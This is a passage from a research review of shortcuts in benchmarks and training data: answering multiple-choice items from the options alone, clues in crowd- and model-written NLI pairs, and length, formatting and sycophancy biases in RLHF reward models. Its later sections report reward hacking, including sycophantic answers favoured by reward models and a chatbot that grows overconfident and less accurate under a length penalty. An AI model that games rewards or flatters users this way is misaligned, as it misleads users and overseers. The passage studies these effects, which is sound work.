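The link between right answers and well-guessed questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that picks the right option for a superficial reason can easily come up with a question to fit it afterwards. The researchers checked that the models' written reasoning was consistent with their answers, but they treat that reasoning only as tentative evidence of how the models chose.

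In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had three models answer items from 12 benchmarks without seeing the question, then guess what it was. The researchers counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right option but guessed a different question. On TruthfulQA, this stricter test reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. More than a fifth of the items in SocialIQA, a test of social common sense written by crowd workers, still had shortcuts.

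The figure of 6% is probably too low. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined the 790 pairs of right and wrong answers in TruthfulQA's second version. Their classifier used only six features of each answer, including its length and how many negative and hedging words it contained. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and it was too simple to have inferred any questions. Without the count of negative words, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negation is a partly legitimate clue, since the truthful answer to a question about a misconception is often "no", but a model could still score better by favouring negative answers without knowing the facts.

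Namjoo and colleagues found much stronger clues in HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers. The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. They also removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the clues. The six features were almost useless on the 476 pairs that remained. Like GoldenSwag, the cleaned set could still contain clues of other kinds.

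### When knowledge makes the question unnecessary

Filtering has another weakness if stronger models can answer more items without the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and removed items that it answered correctly at least five times. He then tested other models on the options of the remaining 8,128 items.

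Some models have a habit of choosing a particular position, which can look like knowledge if the right answer is often there. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score that each model's habit alone would produce:

expected score = Σ (share of the model's answers in a position × share of right answers in that position)

Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 92% of the time. The first option was correct for 29% of the items, so choosing it so often accounts for almost all of the model's score.

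| Model | Options only | Expected from habit | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The filter worked for the model that did the filtering but not for the strongest of the other models. Fourteen others that took no part in the filtering, including Llama 3.1 8B, had an excess of at most about three points.

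The exam and its answers had been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorised them. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it, a task that knowledge of the law would not help with. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording for 8.6% of the options tested and GPT-5.4 for 6.4%. But without the question, neither model did better on those items than on the others, so memorisation probably does not explain much of their success.

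Superficial clues do not explain the result either, since always choosing the longest option or the one with the most words scored 30% at best. The options are complete legal statements, and a model that knows the law can often tell which one is true. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to perform *minor* everyday transactions, and a wrong one says *various* everyday transactions. Choosing between them takes legal knowledge, but an exam that can be answered from the options alone tests whether a model recognises correct law, which is only part of answering a legal question. The problem disappeared on LEXam, another set of law questions, where the options had the form "i and iii" and meant nothing without the question.

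### How much the options raise ordinary scores

All of these tests hide the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the effect of the options when the question is there too. They compared 27 models' scores on multiple-choice questions with their scores on the same questions in free-text form. With k options, a model that solves a share F of the questions by itself and guesses the rest should score F + (1 − F)/k. Anything above that is what the researchers call exploitation:

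E = multiple-choice score − [F + (1 − F)/k]

A model that answers 60% of questions in free text should score 70% with four options. If it scores 82%, E is 12 points.

Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored much higher on multiple-choice questions than on free-text ones. When models reasoned before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text ability. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce how much models exploited the options. Replacing one option with a statement that no other option is correct worked better. Some of this exploitation is sensible, such as noticing a mistake because the calculated answer is not among the options, but people who use these models rarely supply a list of options.

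Chandak and colleagues propose giving the model only the question, without answer options, and having a second model compare its written answer with the correct one. On two difficult benchmarks, they tested only questions with a single clear answer, which excluded more than half of the questions. On those that remained from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, scores were more than 20% lower than with multiple choice, and the best model they tested scored 60%.

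The ranking of the models changed too, so the format can affect which model looks best. In *BenchMarker*, by contrast, removing the items with shortcuts left the ranking of ten models unchanged. That comparison kept the multiple-choice format and used the strict definition of a shortcut, so it cannot rule out the wider effect that Chandak and colleagues found. The ten models also differed greatly in ability, and small distortions would matter more between models of similar ability.

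### Which harm has shrunk

The shortcuts that earlier models learned from crowd workers' habits probably harm users less now. A prompted model does not depend on one NLI dataset to learn entailment, and by 2024 the best ones did well on several of these datasets without fine-tuning. The risk remains for anyone who fine-tunes a model on a small or narrow set of examples, as the results for LLaMA and Qwen show.

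Current models may still depend too much on familiar words in other tasks. In *Caliper* (2026), replacing familiar nouns lowered the average accuracy of nine leading models by 29.6 points on a test of counterfactual reasoning and by 18.0 points on a test of cause and effect. Not all of this drop comes from shortcuts, because people also use what they know about things to judge what would happen to those things.

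Large language models can still answer many multiple-choice benchmark questions from the answer options alone. The strongest models can do this even on questions that remain after a weaker model has screened out those it could answer this way. Models' scores therefore overstate how well they would answer the same questions without options, whether they rely on superficial clues or real knowledge.

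## Does the problem go away if models write the examples, or if people only rate them?

Many of the clues in NLI data seem to come from asking people to write a sentence to fit a label. Newer ways of collecting data avoid this by having a language model write the examples, or by asking people only to choose between model-written texts.

### SNLI's instructions, given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak gave four language models almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers received, along with a third of the captions from SNLI's training set. This produced 133,629 training pairs per model. The researchers then checked the labels of 300 pairs from each model by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral 7B's, compared with 92.7% for a sample from SNLI. They dropped the fourth model, PaLM 2, after agreeing with only 77% of its labels.

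Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the other three models' data, compared with 72% on SNLI. The clues were also concentrated in fewer words. A word-counting classifier limited to the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each model's data, far higher than on SNLI. The samples in the table are the same size, so the counts are comparable.

| Writer | Word | Uses | Share of uses with one label |
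|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | *sleeping* | 1,747 | 84% contradiction |
| GPT-4 | *swimming* | 16,281 | 92% contradiction |
| Llama 2 | *person* | 22,264 | 81% entailment |
| Mistral 7B | *There* | 16,707 | 99% entailment |

GPT-4 used the phrase *swimming in a pool* more than 10,000 times, and about a third of its contradictions mention swimming. Mistral used *sitting on a bench* about as often. These phrases are stock ways to write a contradiction, as *sleeping* was for the crowd workers. Other clues are words from the sample sentences in the instructions. *Outdoors* appears in the sample entailment, and 97% of GPT-4's 8,182 uses of it are in entailments. *Catch* appears in the sample neutral hypothesis, and 95% of Llama's uses of it are in neutral hypotheses.

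The experiment probably exaggerates the repetition. SNLI's workers could read advice against reusing a sentence, but the models could not follow it because they did not see what they had written for other captions. Each dataset also reflects the habits of one model given one prompt, while about 2,500 people wrote SNLI.

Wrong labels complicate the result too. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with only 70% of Mistral's entailments and 73% of Llama's. A classifier can still recognise a mislabelled hypothesis as an attempt at entailment, so its score partly measures how easy it is to tell which instruction the language model was following.

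### Habits that people and models share

BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, but only 72% of SNLI's own. The word-counting classifier correctly labelled 82% and 64%. GPT-4's hypotheses must therefore contain many of the same clues as the crowd workers', and contain them more consistently. GPT-4 also wrote general statements for entailment, added purposes and relationships for neutral, and named incompatible activities for contradiction.

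Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's. Perhaps the models use only a few of the workers' many strategies. A classifier trained on SNLI would then learn the clues in the models' hypotheses, but one trained on a model's hypotheses would miss many of the clues in SNLI.

These results support the view that the task itself creates many of the clues, because GPT-4 earns nothing by working quickly. But GPT-4 learned to write from human text, which may have included SNLI. It did not simply copy the corpus, since on average only about 20% of the distinct words across a GPT-4 hypothesis and its SNLI counterpart appeared in both, and Proebsting and Poliak found little sign of paraphrasing when they read thousands of examples. It could still have picked up the workers' habits, though. A writing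 task with no published examples would be a better test of whether people and models arrive at the same formulas independently.

Some crowdsourced data may already be partly model-written. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarisation task had probably used language models. If people who write NLI hypotheses do the same, hiring more of them will not dilute the resulting clues, because many may use the same model.

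### Whether training on model-written pairs makes a model worse

Strong clues in a dataset do not prove that a model trained on it will fail elsewhere, and Proebsting and Poliak leave that question open. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested how training on model-written examples affects performance on HANS, the challenge set on which relying on shared words gives wrong answers. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to write pairs like MNLI's and used it to generate 1.8 million. They also trained six classifiers from the same base model on different amounts of MNLI, from none to almost the whole training set. They then trained each classifier further on 18,020 to 73,080 pairs, either written by the Llama model or taken from MNLI.

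The researchers expected the model's pairs to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS. This happened only for the classifier that started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. HANS accuracy also fell for the classifier trained on nearly all of MNLI, but it didn't fall steadily as new data was added. In most settings, adding the same number of extra MNLI pairs helped HANS accuracy more, or hurt it less, than the model's pairs did.

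Zhang and Pavlick's counts suggest why the damage was limited. The premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 3.9% of the model's entailed pairs, compared with 1.6% of MNLI's. But non-entailed pairs with full overlap also became more common. Entailments made up about 92% of the model's full-overlap pairs and 90% of MNLI's, so the correlation was only slightly stronger. When the researchers selected model-written pairs so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero.

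This result is compatible with Proebsting and Poliak's. Zhang and Pavlick's model learned from hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs and seems to have roughly reproduced the proportions in that data, whereas GPT-4 worked from short instructions. In addition, HANS tests reliance on word overlap, which a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect.

Model-written data can give better results than human-written data. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) generated about 685,000 pairs covering 38 kinds of text, from legal documents to song lyrics. One model wrote the premises, and another, trained on MNLI, added hypotheses and labels. They tested models trained on this data on TRUE, a set of 11 tasks about factual consistency. A small T5 model scored around 7% higher on average than one trained on the best of MNLI, ANLI and WANLI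 (WANLI also contains model-written pairs). The gain for the largest T5 was about 2%.

The new dataset was larger and more varied than MNLI, so the gain does not show that it was free of clues. When Hosseini and colleagues had a model with 3 billion parameters write the examples, it often produced entailments by copying part of the premise and contradictions by making a simple change such as adding a negation, much as crowd workers had done. A model with 540 billion parameters wrote more inventive hypotheses.

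Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues also found in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) that the difficulty of the examples matters. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs raised its SNLI accuracy from 85.0% to 92.5%, but lowered its average accuracy on difficult datasets from other sources from 64.8% to 59.6%. Replacing some of the SNLI pairs with model-written ones from other subject areas helped on easier out-of-domain datasets. Results on difficult ones also improved only when the researchers asked for longer premises and for hypotheses that depended on several parts of the premise.

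### Building pairs from existing annotations

Dataset builders can also avoid asking people or models to invent a sentence for each label. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* introduces HEntailment, a Hebrew dataset built from existing question-answering, summary and paraphrase data. A language model turned questions and their answers into statements for some of the entailed pairs. A program made contradictions by editing true statements, such as by swapping a name or a number, and a language model discarded faulty ones. Neutral hypotheses came from other documents on similar topics.

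The researchers excluded six editing rules, including one that negated the verb, because a hypothesis-only classifier could recognise their output. They then compared three Hebrew datasets by training a classifier on 5,700 hypotheses from each. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| HEntailment | existing Hebrew annotations | 42.4% |
| LCHAIM | translation of ConTRoL, an English dataset | 46.6% |
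| HebNLI | translation of MNLI | 57.8% |

The score on HebNLI suggests that the crowd workers' clues can remain after translation. HEntailment's advantage over LCHAIM is small enough to be due to chance. The test would also miss any clue that requires both sentences. For instance, a neutral hypothesis from another document may share fewer words with the premise than an edited version of a true statement.

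### When people choose between two answers

To train a chatbot, developers often show people two model-written answers to the same request and ask which is better. A reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the usual loss for one pair of answers:

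loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))]

The loss is 0.69 if both answers receive the same score and 0.13 if the chosen one scores two points higher. Any feature that is more common in chosen answers can therefore help reduce the average loss, whether or not it makes an answer better.

Length can become a clue if raters assume a longer answer is more informative without checking what it adds. Formatting can become a clue if they choose answers with lists more often, and agreement can become one if they favour answers that flatter them or confirm what they already think. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such flattering or agreeable answers sycophancy.

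In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of length using a set of conversations in which people had chosen the longer answer 58% of the time. They trained ordinary reward models from two language models, then corrected versions whose scores were less closely related to length. The table shows how often each version gave the chosen answer the higher score.

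| Reward model | Chosen answer longer | Rejected answer longer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

When the rejected answer was longer, the ordinary Gemma model did slightly worse than chance. This comparison, like the one between easy and hard SNLI items, is not conclusive, because pairs in which people rejected the longer answer may be harder to judge for other reasons. The corrected models' overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that they could largely make up for relying less on length.

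Some of the recorded choices also seem to be mistakes. Min and colleagues looked for training pairs that made a reward model worse at recognising good answers that were concise or free of flattery. Human annotators judged that 47 of 100 flagged pairs had the wrong answer marked as better. Because the method selected suspicious pairs, this figure does not show how common such errors are in the whole dataset.

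### Biases in the data, in reward models and in people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

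To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it while keeping the rest of the content. The model then rewrote each result without the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared the two versions for each of 100 questions per feature.

On average, the strength of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (r = −0.12) and moderately positively with a reward model's choices (r = +0.36). The reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people often preferred too.

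General-purpose language models used as judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight imbalances in the training data into much stronger preferences. Their results are consistent with this, but the reward models could also have inherited some preferences from the language models they were built on. Training otherwise identical reward models on balanced and unbalanced data would help separate the two causes. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have noticed the exaggerated features more easily than they would in ordinary answers.

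### Sometimes the longer answer is better

Correlations are harder to call spurious in preference data than in NLI. Whether a caption contradicts a hypothesis does not depend on which sentence the annotator likes, but a reward model is supposed to predict what people like. If people want more detail, a response's length is real evidence about the correct label.

Zhao and colleagues caution that their own correction could make the reward model worse at predicting what people want if it removes all correlation between length and score. People often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a short, vague one, and some requests explicitly ask for a long answer.

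The bias is easier to demonstrate when we know which answers are correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems to compare how often five reward models ranked a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was concise and when it was padded. Length should make little difference, because padding does not change whether the answer is right.

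An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, more often ranked a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. A reward model can therefore be biased for or against length, and making it prefer shorter answers does not mean that it judges length appropriately.

Agreement with the user is a different problem, because a developer may not want the chatbot to tell people what they want to hear, even if they prefer it. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. These choices can be judged wrong without relying on people's preferences, because the suggested answers were false.

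### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

When Hu and colleagues restricted negation in their Chinese dataset, the word *only* became a new clue to contradiction. Similar problems can arise with reward models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated one of the five features. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with vagueness and jargon improving most. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

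Fein and colleagues tried removing a bias from the reward model's internal representation instead. They computed the average difference between its representations of, say, padded and concise answers, then subtracted the part of each new representation that lay in that direction. This reduced the biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty. It did not work well for sycophancy, because making the models less likely to back wrong suggestions also reduced helpful agreement or created other problems.

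A correction may also look successful until a chatbot trains against it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model using a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length:

adjusted score = original score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They tried three values of λ and repeated the training four times for each. The table compares training with no penalty (λ = 0) to training with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

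| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction reduces the reward for one feature, training pushes the model harder towards others that still raise the score. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models also penalise it, so a length penalty adds to the pressure on the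 chatbot to sound certain.

The comparison with λ = 0 shows that the penalty caused the changes, but not that this mechanism explains all of them. Shorter answers may leave a small model less room to work out or recall a fact, which could lower accuracy even if confidence did not rise. Confidence rose by only 0.04 on average, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The researchers also found no significant change in sycophancy, so the pressure did not spread to every other bias.

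Lamparth and colleagues also prove a more general result, that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers quality, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Developers usually test on such a collection, but the chatbot later learns to produce different answers. This resembles Verma's distinction between the examples in a dataset and those a model meets in use. To prove the result, they construct four cases with identical test results, which differ only in the chatbot's starting behaviour and lead to different outcomes after training.

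Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the quality of the answers a chatbot produced or a reward model selected had improved, but did not report how the other relevant features had changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select its answers, then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. This would still miss a shift towards any feature that was not measured.
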